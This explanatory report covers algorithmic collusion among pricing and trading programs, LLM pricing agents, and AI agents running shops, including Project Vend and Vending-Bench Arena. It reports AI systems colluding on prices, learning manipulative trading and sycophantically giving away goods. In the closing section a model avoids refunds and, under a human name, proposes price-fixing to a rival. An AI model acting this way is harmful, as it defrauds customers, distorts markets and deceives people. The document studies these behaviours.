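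A comparable test for rents would be based on whether neighbouring landlords share a vendor. When RealPage bought LRO, some neighbours that had used competing products became customers of the same company. If a shared vendor raises rents, their rents should have risen relative to those in similar areas where the purchase didn't change which neighbours shared a vendor, at least after RealPage began to combine the data. RealPage could have run a better test by leaving competitors' data out of its recommendations for randomly chosen buildings and checking whether the recommended rents fell. Its code would also show whether the program evaluated a rent by one building's revenue or by the revenue of all RealPage's customers.

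### What the sellers wanted

Neither bookseller wanted a price that nobody would pay. The Amazon sellers who bought repricing tools presumably wanted more sales, and many may not have foreseen that their competitors' tools would match their price cuts. Resetting is different because its designers built it to make competitors raise their prices.

Assad and colleagues report that Kantify, a Belgian vendor of pricing software for petrol stations, advertised avoiding price wars as a benefit. An owner who bought the software for that reason wanted weaker competition, but probably did not know that the gain would depend on a nearby competitor. Another vendor said that 80 to 90 percent of owners did not change its program's default operation, so the vendor's choices may matter more than the owner's. Landlords bought their pricing software to increase revenue, but whether they also meant to coordinate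 is disputed. Clark and Ershov report that the software vendor RealPage faced more than 20 lawsuits over that claim by 2023.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, more directly accuses Amazon of acting with intent. It alleges that Amazon created a secret algorithm, code-named Project Nessie, to find products for which other online shops would follow its price increases. The FTC says this brought Amazon more than $1 billion. Marianas Variety's *US judge sets October 2026 trial for FTC antitrust suit against Amazon* reports that Amazon, responding to the lawsuit as a whole, said the FTC had confused "common retail practices" with anticompetitive conduct and had identified no harm to consumers.

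If the allegation is true, Amazon deliberately used the same effect as in the two-firm market, where a seller earns the most by charging 70 when its rival copies its price. The other shops may have set their software to match Amazon only to avoid losing customers. They would then have raised their prices without planning to, and earned more as a result.

No court has yet decided whether the allegation is true. Judge John Chun allowed the FTC's case to go ahead in 2024 but dismissed some claims by states that had joined the case, according to Fortune (2024). In March 2025 New Jersey and Pennsylvania lost their claims over what Law360 called Amazon's "price hike project". The FTC has since accused Amazon of using self-deleting messages to hide evidence about other pricing rules, and Amazon calls the accusation reckless. The trial has been moved to 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon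 antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025).

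## Trading agents that learn to collude or manipulate

Traders who know more than the rest of the market can avoid competing with each other by placing smaller orders, much as sellers do by raising prices. This works because each order moves the price towards what the traders know. In simulations, learning programs learn to place smaller orders without being instructed to cooperate.

### Why informed traders gain by holding back

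The standard model of such trading comes from the economist Albert Kyle, who published it in 1985. An informed trader knows what an asset will soon be worth. Other people buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, so their orders are effectively random. A market maker sees only the total of all these orders, sets the price and takes the other side. Heavy buying may mean that somebody knows the asset is worth more, so the price rises with the total:

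$$\text{price} = \text{usual value} + \lambda \times \text{total orders}$$

Here λ is the effect of one share on the price. Without the random orders, the market maker could work out the asset's value from the total, and the informed trader would earn nothing.

Suppose the asset is usually worth 100, two informed traders know that today it is worth 112, and each share bought adds 0.01 to the price. Random orders average zero, and the market maker's pricing rule stays fixed.

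| | Shares bought | Average price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 each | 108 | 1,600 each |
| Both hold back | 300 each | 106 | 1,800 each |
| Only one holds back | 450 and 300 | 107.50 | 2,025 and 1,350 |

Each trader's purchases raise the price the other pays, and a trader acting alone ignores that cost. Both earn more if both buy less, but either could then gain by buying more. Similarly, when sellers all charge the monopoly price, each could gain by undercutting the others.

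### Two ways of learning restraint

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced the informed traders with Q-learning programs. Each program receives the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, but not the other program's orders. It then chooses from 15 order sizes. The market maker estimates its pricing rule from past data. They also added investors who ignore news about the asset, selling when its price is above the usual value and buying when it is below.

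Each setting had 1,000 sessions, and each session ran until no program's strategy had changed for a million periods. With two programs and little random trading, the average profit-gain index was about 0.75. This meant profits only about 10 percent above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel of two earns only an eighth more than that level in this market (1,800 against 1,600 in the table).

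When random trading is light, the programs learn a price-trigger strategy. If the asset was worth 112 and both programs had kept their orders small, the price should have been near 106. If the price was well above that, each program places a larger order in the next period. Each has only learned which order size earns the most after such a price, and does not infer that the other may have placed a larger order.

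To test this, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected burst of random orders after training. A burst equal to 0.25 percent of a program's typical order had no effect on later trading. Bursts of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent made both programs trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts. So the programs punished each other even when neither had done anything to provoke it. When the researchers forced one program to place a larger order, it gained in that period and both programs lost in the next. When they hid the previous price from the programs, the index fell to zero.

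The trigger develops because of the order in which the programs learn. Early on, they mostly choose at random, and large orders do best against a random opponent. As the random choices die out, both programs place large orders, prices move a long way and profits are poor. Each program then learns that placing a large order after a modest price leads to this situation, so it lowers its estimate of that order's value. Its estimate for a small order hardly changes, because it has rarely tried one. Eventually the small order has the higher estimate, both programs switch to it, and the better profits reinforce the choice.

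Heavy random trading makes a trigger impossible, because a program can infer little from the last price about what the other program did. The index was lower at moderate levels of random trading, as expected, but it rose again at high levels because of a bias in learning. This table gives a program's profit in the earlier example when the other program buys 300 shares.

| Random orders | Program buys 300 | Program buys 450 |
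|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shares sold | 4,800 | 6,525 |
| None | 1,800 | 2,025 |
| 1,000 shares bought | −1,200 | −2,475 |

The larger order earns 225 more on average, but its results vary more. If a program tries it and gets a bad result, its estimate of what the order earns drops. The program then stops choosing that order, except in random tests that become rarer over time, so the estimate stays too low. After a good result, the program keeps choosing the order, and later results bring the estimate back down to the true average. Only underestimates persist, therefore, and they mostly affect large orders. The programs end up trading as a risk-averse trader would, although nobody programmed them to avoid risk.

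The same bias took over when few of the investors who ignore news were present, no matter how light the random trading was. In that case, the market maker concentrates on working out the asset's value from the orders. Informed traders have to keep their orders small to stay hidden, so random orders dominate the price.

This bias has less effect on a program that changes its estimates more slowly. When there is heavy random trading, a slower learner has a strong advantage over a faster one, but two very slow learners earn much less than two fast ones. When Dou and colleagues let the programs set their own learning rates, the programs settled on fast, crude learning. In a trading firm, though, engineers would probably set the rate, and they would gain from a better program at least until their competitors had one too.

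### Who loses

When both traders in the example hold back, the price stops at 106 instead of 108, so its gap from the true value grows from 4 to 6. Dou and colleagues measure the information in prices by comparing the variance of informed orders with that of random orders. Cutting informed buying from 800 shares to 600 lowers this measure by 44 percent. They also found that collusion made the market less liquid, meaning that the market maker's position had to change more for each random order.

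With light random trading, each program earned about 54 per period in the paper's units, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108 in total. With heavy random trading, the programs earned about the same, but those investors lost 88 and the random traders lost 20. The market maker roughly broke even in both cases.

### Whether this is collusion

Fortune (2025) reported that AI trading programs "pervasively form price-fixing cartels" in simulated markets. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, whereas the Wharton paper's abstract states that there was no agreement, communication or intent.

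Traders hold back even when they compete. The two competing traders in the example stop at 800 shares, although the asset would still be cheap until they had bought 1,200. But the profit-gain index starts from that competitive level, so it counts only restraint beyond that. Brown has a stronger point about the word "collusion". Dou and colleagues call an outcome collusive if profits are above the competitive level and each trader could gain for a while by deviating at the others' expense. Their definition does not require a threat of punishment, which economists usually treat as essential to collusion.

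A study of electricity markets offers a stricter standard. In these markets, each generator declares a cost per unit, and the operator picks the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading the lines. The declared costs also determine the price at each location, so a generator may profit by overstating its own. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, propose three tests that go beyond comparing profits with the competitive level, which is hard to calculate for a realistic network:

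- Switch one generator to whatever bid earns most immediately. The others should lower their bids for a time, which hurts the deviator, and then return to their earlier bids.
- Train the programs again with little memory and little weight on future profit. Prices and profits should fall.
- Let each generator in turn switch to its most profitable bid. The first to do so should gain initially and end up worse off than before.

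One study trained programs to bid for four generators on a small electricity network with fixed demand. Each program saw its own output and profit and the price at every location, but not the other bids. In some cases the programs kept profits high in ways that tests identified as collusive, and in others profits were high without clear signs of collusion. The network was adapted from one designed to make strong collusion possible, so the results are weak evidence of how common collusion would be elsewhere.

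The price trigger of Dou and colleagues does well on comparable tests. Both programs respond to a forced large order, the deviating program gains and then loses, and the index rises with the weight on future profit. The learning bias does badly because the other program does not respond at all and the weight on future profit makes little difference. Brown's objection therefore applies more strongly to the learning bias. But the other investors lose about 108 in total under either mechanism.

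### Two programs selling the same share

Programs that carry out large orders have a similar incentive when two of them are selling the same company's shares. Suppose each has 100 shares to sell over two hours, the price starts at $10, and each share sold permanently lowers it by 1 cent. All sales in an hour are made at the price at the end of that hour, so the second-hour price is always $8.

| Sold in the first hour | First-hour price | Revenue |
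|---|---|---|
| 50 each | $9.00 | $850 each |
| 75 and 50 | $8.75 | $856 and $838 |
| 67 each | $8.66 | $844 each |

Selling at an even pace is best for the two sellers together, but each gains by selling ahead of the other. If both do this, they end up near the competitive outcome in the last row. Buyers then benefit because they pay less in the first hour.

Lillo and Macrì trained two programs on a longer version of this problem in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2026, first released in 2024). The programs learned schedules close to the best joint one, and these still beat the competitive outcome when prices were more or less volatile than in training. The result does not show whether any threat kept the programs from racing.

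In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained ten pairs of programs for 40,000 sales each, with ten trading periods per sale. In all ten pairs, both programs had lower costs than in the competitive outcome. They then trained a new program against a fixed copy of the average schedule to find out how a seller could exploit it. The new program sold at a lower cost in every run, so sellers had an incentive to deviate.

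Next they forced one program in each original pair to make the first trade of this profitable deviation. The other program sold faster in periods 2 to 5, which pushed the price down while the deviator still had shares to sell. In every run, this response cost the deviator more than it had gained, whichever program deviated.

A seller might sell faster when the price falls just to protect itself. Koulouris and Campajola found that the responding program had schedules available that were more profitable for it and less damaging to the deviator, so self-protection does not fully explain the response. The program may also have failed to learn those schedules, as the programs with the learning bias failed to learn the value of large orders.

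The experiment also had almost no random price movement, so a drop in the price clearly showed that the other program had sold. Heavy random trading stopped the programs of Dou and colleagues from learning a trigger, so the punishment here might not survive in a noisy market. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) examines enforcement among language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning.

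### Learning to manipulate

A single trading program can learn to manipulate a market, whereas collusion takes at least two traders. Traders watch the orders waiting in a market for signs of supply and demand, so a program's orders can change what other traders do. If the program is rewarded only for profit, it will learn to favour any pattern of orders that tends to precede a profitable price. The reward is the same whether the program predicted the other traders correctly or misled them. This is an objective gap, because the designer specified profit but not honest dealing.

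*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader who wants a portfolio to grow quickly. The trader can wait, trade honestly or try to manipulate the price. Honest orders sometimes fail because nobody wants the other side of the trade, and manipulation can remove that obstacle. In an illustration based on American share indexes from early 1995, the manipulative strategy produced the most growth. The researchers wanted to show regulators which market conditions make manipulation attractive. Their model shows why a learner might prefer manipulation, but because they included it among the permitted actions, it doesn't show that a learner would discover it unaided.

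Laws that depend on intent are hard to apply to a trading program that learns to spoof. Spoofing means placing an order with the intention of cancelling it. Prosecutors could look for that intention in the modified program that Navinder Sarao used, but a learning program's records contain estimates of how profitable each action is. Its cancellations are weak evidence of intent, because legitimate programs also cancel orders all the time as prices change. The designers may have asked only for profit. Intent would be easier to show if the firm had noticed the pattern and left the program running.

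Martínez-Miranda and colleagues also modelled pinging, in which a trader places orders and cancels them almost immediately to detect large hidden orders. Pinging resembles spoofing, but its legal status is less clear. A reward based only on profit does not take this legal difference into account.

### From simulations to real markets

All the learned behaviour described above comes from simulations. Fair Observer's *How AI-Powered Collusion in Stock Trading Could Hurt Price Formation* (November 2023) reported that there was no evidence yet of AI collusion in financial markets. Dou and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and note that real trading programs may not rely on Q-learning.

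Their programs also needed between 20 million and about 50 billion periods to settle. Fast trading does not solve this problem, because each period in the model ends when the asset's true value becomes known. The paper's example is an option or future about to expire. A firm that traded 1,000 of these every trading day would need almost 80 years to reach 20 million. It would have to train its software in a simulation first, as a shop with a pricing program would.

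Some learning software has already reached financial markets. Dou and colleagues report that the SEC approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning. Lillo and Macrì cite an estimate that algorithms drove 92 percent of foreign-exchange trading in 2019, but that figure does not show how many of those algorithms learned from reward. Collusion would be hard to detect. A regulator can see that a fund placed a small order, but to tell whether the order was too small, the regulator would need to know what information the fund had and how much it would have bought if it were competing.

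Officials have voiced concerns that go beyond this evidence. According to Dou and colleagues, the SEC has warned about collusion between trading programs, and Gary Gensler, then its chair, said that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. The paper gives no data to support this claim about real markets. In a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, Goldstein (2026) suggested that competition rules may need to change for non-human traders. This is his view, not the bank's.

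In 2025, the Bank of England raised a different concern, that trading models might learn to profit from market stress. A program could learn this in the same way as manipulation. If it earned most on turbulent days, and some of its orders made turbulence more likely, its estimates of those orders' value would rise. Dou and colleagues' simulations cannot show whether this would happen, because their market has no crises and the random orders vary by the same amount in every period.

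## Language models that set prices

The learning programs in the earlier simulations needed between hundreds of thousands and billions of rounds to settle. A large language model can set plausible prices from the start because it is already trained. Its training text includes textbook accounts of competition and price wars. The owner chooses how to word the goal, but not which patterns of reasoning from that text the model applies when it sets prices.

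*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) names Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the firms that have adopted generative AI for pricing. These uses are too recent to have produced much public data, so nearly all the evidence comes from experiments.

### How wording changes the price

Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set prices for each seller in the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. In every round, the model received its goal, its cost, a price ceiling, and the last 100 rounds of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit. It also received its own notes from the previous round, because it otherwise keeps no memory between rounds. The researchers did not give it the demand formula or tell it that its rival was a computer program,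 and the two sellers could not exchange messages.

The researchers compared two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority. The profit prompt added that the model "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt allowed risky or aggressive price tests and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". The researchers ran each prompt 21 times for 300 rounds and reported results from the last 50 rounds of each run.

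With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The average profit corresponds to a profit-gain index of about 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profit was close to the monopoly level. The remark about lower prices gave the model no new information, because agents with the profit prompt consistently answered yes when the researchers asked whether undercutting usually sells more.

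A shopkeeper could easily write either prompt without thinking about competitors. Asking the model whether it would help a user collude would reveal little, because GPT-4 answered no when asked directly.

The effect has the same direction in another model, but the price level differs. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the profit prompt and 29 percent with the undercutting prompt, and only about 5 percent of profit-prompt runs ended above the monopoly price. When Fish and colleagues tried the profit prompt on the newer GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was roughly 1.8.

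They also tried to weaken the effect by adding to the undercutting prompt that profit now is always preferable to profit later, but prices did not change. By contrast, when Calvano and colleagues gave future profit little weight in Q-learning programs, the programs' high prices mostly disappeared. The added prompt is a weaker test, because even a seller that discounts later profit by only 5 percent a round prefers profit now, and a price cut can still be unprofitable for that seller.

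### Notes about price wars

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the 88,419 sentences in the agents' written plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. About 60 percent came from agents with the profit prompt.

A model's written reasons may not influence what it does, so the researchers tested whether the pricing agent's reasons did. They reset each run to an early round, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes, and let it choose a price again. Across 3,024 such tests, prices were 0.039 higher on average than in the original runs. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, prices were 0.038 lower. Erasing the notes cannot explain both results, so the content of the inserted sentences must have mattered. However, the effect is small next to the gap of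 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices, and the tests show only that such a sentence can raise prices, not that it usually does.

Fish and colleagues also looked for punishment in the agents' prices. When the rival's price was 0.10 lower, an agent's next price was on average about 0.010 lower with the profit prompt and about 0.002 lower with the undercutting prompt. They read this as a sign of rewards and punishments. But a seller that maximises only its current profit will also lower its price when its rival does, because its own most profitable price has fallen.

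### Forcing one seller to cheat

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu designed a test that separates the two explanations. They copy a running market, including both sellers' histories and notes, and force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round. They then compare the other seller's behaviour in the copy and the original. For example, both sellers might be charging 1.81 when the researchers force one down to 1.63. If the other seller charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, which counts as a response of 1.

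Both markets use the same random numbers, so any difference should come from the forced cut. This worked well for models run on the researchers' own computers, where 94 to 98 percent of answers were identical without a forced cut. Only 23 to 45 percent were identical for models accessed through OpenAI's service, so those results are noisier.

A seller that maximises today's profit would respond to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price by 0.29 to 0.44 times as much. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it is larger than that and makes the cut unprofitable for the rival. As a check, they told one model to hold the monopoly price and punish any cut. It lowered its price by 1.72 times the rival's cut, and the cut lost the rival money. They also gave a model the prompt of Fish and colleagues but told it that only the current round counted. A seller that ignores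 the future has no reason to punish a rival, but the model's prices still followed its rival's with a coefficient of 0.21, twice what Fish and colleagues had found with the profit prompt.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, in the same market. The training method, GRPO, runs several versions of the same session and makes the model more likely to choose prices that earned more than the average across those versions. Before training, the model typically charged 8.60 for a product that cost it 1. It learned different behaviour depending on its training partner. The table shows the results when two copies of the trained model competed, with a pair of Q-learning programs for comparison.

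| Seller | Usual price | Response to a forced cut | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning program | 1.80 | 1.30 | No |
| Model trained against its own copies | 1.50 | 0 | No |
| Model trained against a rival that copied its last price | 2.00 | 0 | Yes |
| Model trained against a rival that cheated (first of nine runs) | 2.00 | 1.00 | No |

The model that trained against its own copies learned to set its price at its cost plus 0.50, regardless of what the other seller did. This was close to the competitive price, so cutting it further would not have increased the model's profit.

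Against a rival that copied its last price, the model learned to keep its price high because undercutting was unprofitable. That rival never cut its price first, so the model never had to respond to a cut. As a result, two copies of the model charge 2.00, even though either could profit by undercutting the other.

The cheating rival charged the monopoly price but undercut it by 10 to 25 percent in about half of all rounds. A price war would have stopped the cheating for ten rounds and recovered its cost, but the model never learned to start one. In each training run it tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cheat, too rarely for the training to reinforce it. Instead, it learned to match the rival's last price, which was already in its prompt.

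When two copies of this model compete, price matching can deter undercutting, but not reliably. In seven of the nine training runs, the copies kept prices well above the competitive level. In four of those seven, a 10 percent price cut lost money, though only narrowly in two of them. In the other two runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war. Even in pairs that punished larger cuts, a cut of up to 5 percent could be profitable, because 2.00 is above the monopoly price and both sellers gain from lowering their prices slightly.

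Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned to fight the cheating rival in 49 of 50 runs when they had thirty times as much experience as the language model, but in only one of 50 when they had the same amount. The language model did learn to start price wars when Tran and Yu inserted them into a tenth of its responses during training. In three of four runs, though, it started them only in situations like those where the researchers had inserted them.

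The trained models had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial model. Larger models might learn more, but size alone may not be enough, since untrained models of up to 32 billion parameters tried the price war no more often.

Most firms would prompt a model without training it further. Of nine models that Tran and Yu tested this way, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut, matching a 10 percent cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. The sessions lasted 100 rounds, and prices in two sessions were still falling at the end. Fish and colleagues had tested GPT-5.2 in 21 runs of 300 rounds each, so their average price of roughly 1.8 is the better guide to where its prices end up.

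Models that never took part in a price war also mentioned price wars in their notes. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses and the open models in up to 16 percent, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. Searching an agent's notes for threats would therefore give a firm many false alarms.

### One price, several causes

Suppose a product costs 1 and both sellers charge 2.00. Each seller's software might always double its cost, always add 1 to its cost, or match its rival's last price. Two tests can distinguish these rules. The first forces a price cut. The second switches to a currency in which every amount is ten times larger, so the cost is 10 and the competitive price is 14.73.

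| Rule | Price in the new currency | Response to a rival's cut |
|---|---|---|
| Double the cost | 20 | None |
| Add 1 to the cost | 11 | None |
| Match the rival's last price | 20 | A matching cut |

Tran and Yu found behaviour close to each of these. The model that trained against its own copies still added 0.50 in the new currency, and its profits fell to about a tenth of the competitive level. The currency change moved prices relative to the competitive and monopoly levels in six of seven sets of prompted sellers. Numbers in the prompt can affect prices in a similar way. When the researchers added the line "Reference price: 1.34" to the prompt, the untrained Qwen3-0.6B opened at exactly 1.34 about half the time, and its typical price fell from 8.60 to 1.55.

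If both sellers set their prices at double their costs, a simple price test would show either owner that cutting the price raises profit. If the software adds a fixed number to its costs, the owner needs to correct the prompt and test it in several currencies, because adding the same number overcharges customers in one currency and loses the owner money in another. If the sellers match each other's prices, a price test would show that a cut loses money, so someone outside the firms would have to make matching slower or harder.

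The same confusion arises in trading. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B as an informed trader in Kyle's market, where it learned to set its order size equal to the asset value given in its prompt. At one level of random trading in the market, two copies earned 15 percent more than competing traders would, about as much as a perfect cartel. Neither copy responded when the other deviated. With half as much random trading, the same rule made them trade far more aggressively than competitors would.

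None of the prompted models punished deviations in trading either, unless the researchers told them to. When Tran and Yu let two Qwen3-8B traders exchange a short message each round, about four-fifths of the messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat.

Even the Q-learning result of Dou and colleagues looks weaker under this test. In a market with little random trading, Q-learning programs responded to a forced deviation, but too mildly to make it unprofitable.

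### Markets with different models

Competing firms may well use different models or give them different goals. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) started with two sellers that both used the open model DeepSeek-R1, with instructions to maximise long-term profit. The sellers' prices ended 22 percent above the competitive level. The researchers then changed one seller at a time.

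| Second seller | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Same model and instructions | 22% |
| Told to maximise short-term profit | 10% |
| Sellers have unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| Q-learning program, still learning | 8% |
| Q-learning program, no longer learning | 2% |
| Smaller version of the same model | 21% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience disrupt collusion, but 10 percent is about what one would expect from averaging the two kinds of seller, since two short-term sellers charged roughly the competitive price. The result for unequal data is more informative because both sellers had the same model and the same long-term goal. Pairing a smaller model with a larger one made little difference because the smaller model followed the larger one's price.

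Prices fell unevenly as the number of sellers grew. Three patient sellers ended 36 percent above the competitive price, four ended 11 percent above it and five only 3 percent. The experiments did not force any seller to cheat, so they cannot show how much of the increase depended on punishment.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran a larger comparison in the same kind of market with four sellers, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. He used the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning at its lowest setting and a shortened profit prompt. He ran each combination 20 times, with 200 rounds per run.

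| Sellers | Average price | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

GPT's score was negative because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing, not because it competed hard. Something similar happened in four of the all-Gemini runs, where every seller opened at 3.00 and stayed there, earning less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative outcome.

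Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding Gemini to a market of Claude or DeepSeek sellers tended to raise profits. Gemini always opened at 3.00, higher than the other models' average opening prices, and stopped lowering its price after about 30 rounds. The market with one of each model was clearly more competitive than the average single-model market, but the effects of individual pairings were too uncertain to rely on once Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

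The seller that kept prices high earned less than the one that undercut it. In the market that Gemini shared with DeepSeek, Gemini's average price was 1.85 and DeepSeek's was 1.79. At those prices, the demand formula gives each Gemini seller about 20 percent of buyers and a profit of 0.167 a round, while each DeepSeek seller gets 25 percent and earns 0.197. The gap lasted because Gemini rarely cut its own price in response. After round 30, it did so after only 22 percent of new undercuts, and Claude after only 18 percent. Across the pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT.

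This weak retaliation suggests that much of the high pricing in these markets came from the prices the models started with and when they stopped adjusting them. Forcing a price cut would test that directly. Lee expects the ranking of the models to change as providers update them, and larger models or different prompts might also change it.

A firm choosing among these four models by profit might pick DeepSeek, which did best when its rivals kept prices high. If all four firms chose DeepSeek, their profit-gain index would fall to 0.24, and most of the benefit would go to their customers.

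## Language-model agents that run a business

The language models in the pricing experiments could only set prices. An agent that runs a whole shop also chooses the stock, bargains with suppliers and answers customers.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to reply to customers, who wrote to it on the office's messaging service. People from Andon Labs restocked the shop and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler. According to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the agent owned a vending machine, its task was to "generate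 profits from it by stocking it with popular products", and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

The shop lost money. Its value fell most steeply after the agent bought a batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others made similar requests, and the agent quoted prices without checking its costs. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It gave Anthropic's staff 25 percent off, although they made up about 99 percent of its customers. That discount meant a loss on any item whose normal margin was less than a quarter of its price. When an employee questioned the policy, the agent agreed and said it would drop the codes, but within days it was offering them again.

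The agent's instructions were to make a profit, but it spent its day talking to people who wanted cheaper snacks. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to give them what they asked for.

The agent also made errors unrelated to pleasing customers. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Over two days it also claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what caused this episode.

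### Procedures, tools and a chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase in which newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, ran the business and opened machines in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

Several new tools addressed particular mistakes. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item. It could send payment links, so customers paid before it ordered their goods. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a person looked at every purchase. Before quoting for a new product, the agent had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. Anthropic counts this simple procedure among the most effective changes. The agent's prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

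Anthropic also gave the agent a chief executive, a second agent called Seymour Cash. It set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. However, Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and a refund loses more than a discount because it gives up the whole price. The two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared its weaknesses, so one was a poor check on the other. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money despite Seymour Cash's management.

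It is hard to say how much each change helped, because Anthropic kept altering the models, tools and instructions. Many customers had also grown tired of asking for deals by the later months.

Employees kept finding new ways to fool the agents. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Another employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the boss, and it announced that a member of staff was now chief executive. Anthropic then let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try. Futurism reports that the agent in their newsroom started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several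 bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a full-sized shop in San Francisco. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes an agent that handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reported that in its first weeks Luna made mistakes in the staff schedule and placed large, unnecessary orders, including too many candles. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By June, according to Fortune (2026), the company was also running cafés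 this way, and a lead agent directed others that handled purchasing, customers and logistics. The company had built in protections for the people who worked for the agents.

### Vending-Bench and its Arena

Andon Labs' simulation, Vending-Bench, lets researchers repeat the same year of business many times, whereas a real shop can be observed only once and its customers change their habits along the way. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial. Each model's score is its average over five one-year runs.

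The competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, usually puts four agents at one location, where they share the same customers. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules. Each agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and drops out if it fails to pay for ten days in a row. It can see its rivals' prices and stock, send them money or goods, and email them one at a time. Its score is its own profit over the year. The twelve models that have played both versions earned an average of $3,076 alone and $1,447 in the Arena.

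### "Do whatever it takes"

In February 2026 Andon Labs published its results for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's instructions told it to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance after one year of ...". Claude World, an unofficial site for users of Anthropic's software, gives its average final balance as $8,017.59, more than the leading models from OpenAI and Google had earned. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model achieved this partly by avoiding refunds and coordinating prices with rivals.

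In one of its Arena emails, it used a human name and told a competitor run by Gemini 3 Pro that several operators had been discussing prices "to keep margins healthy for everyone". It suggested $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and offered to share its supplier contacts.

The goal explains much of this conduct. A refund reduces the bank balance, goodwill that lasts beyond the year adds nothing to it, and an agent can read "whatever it takes" as permission to be dishonest.

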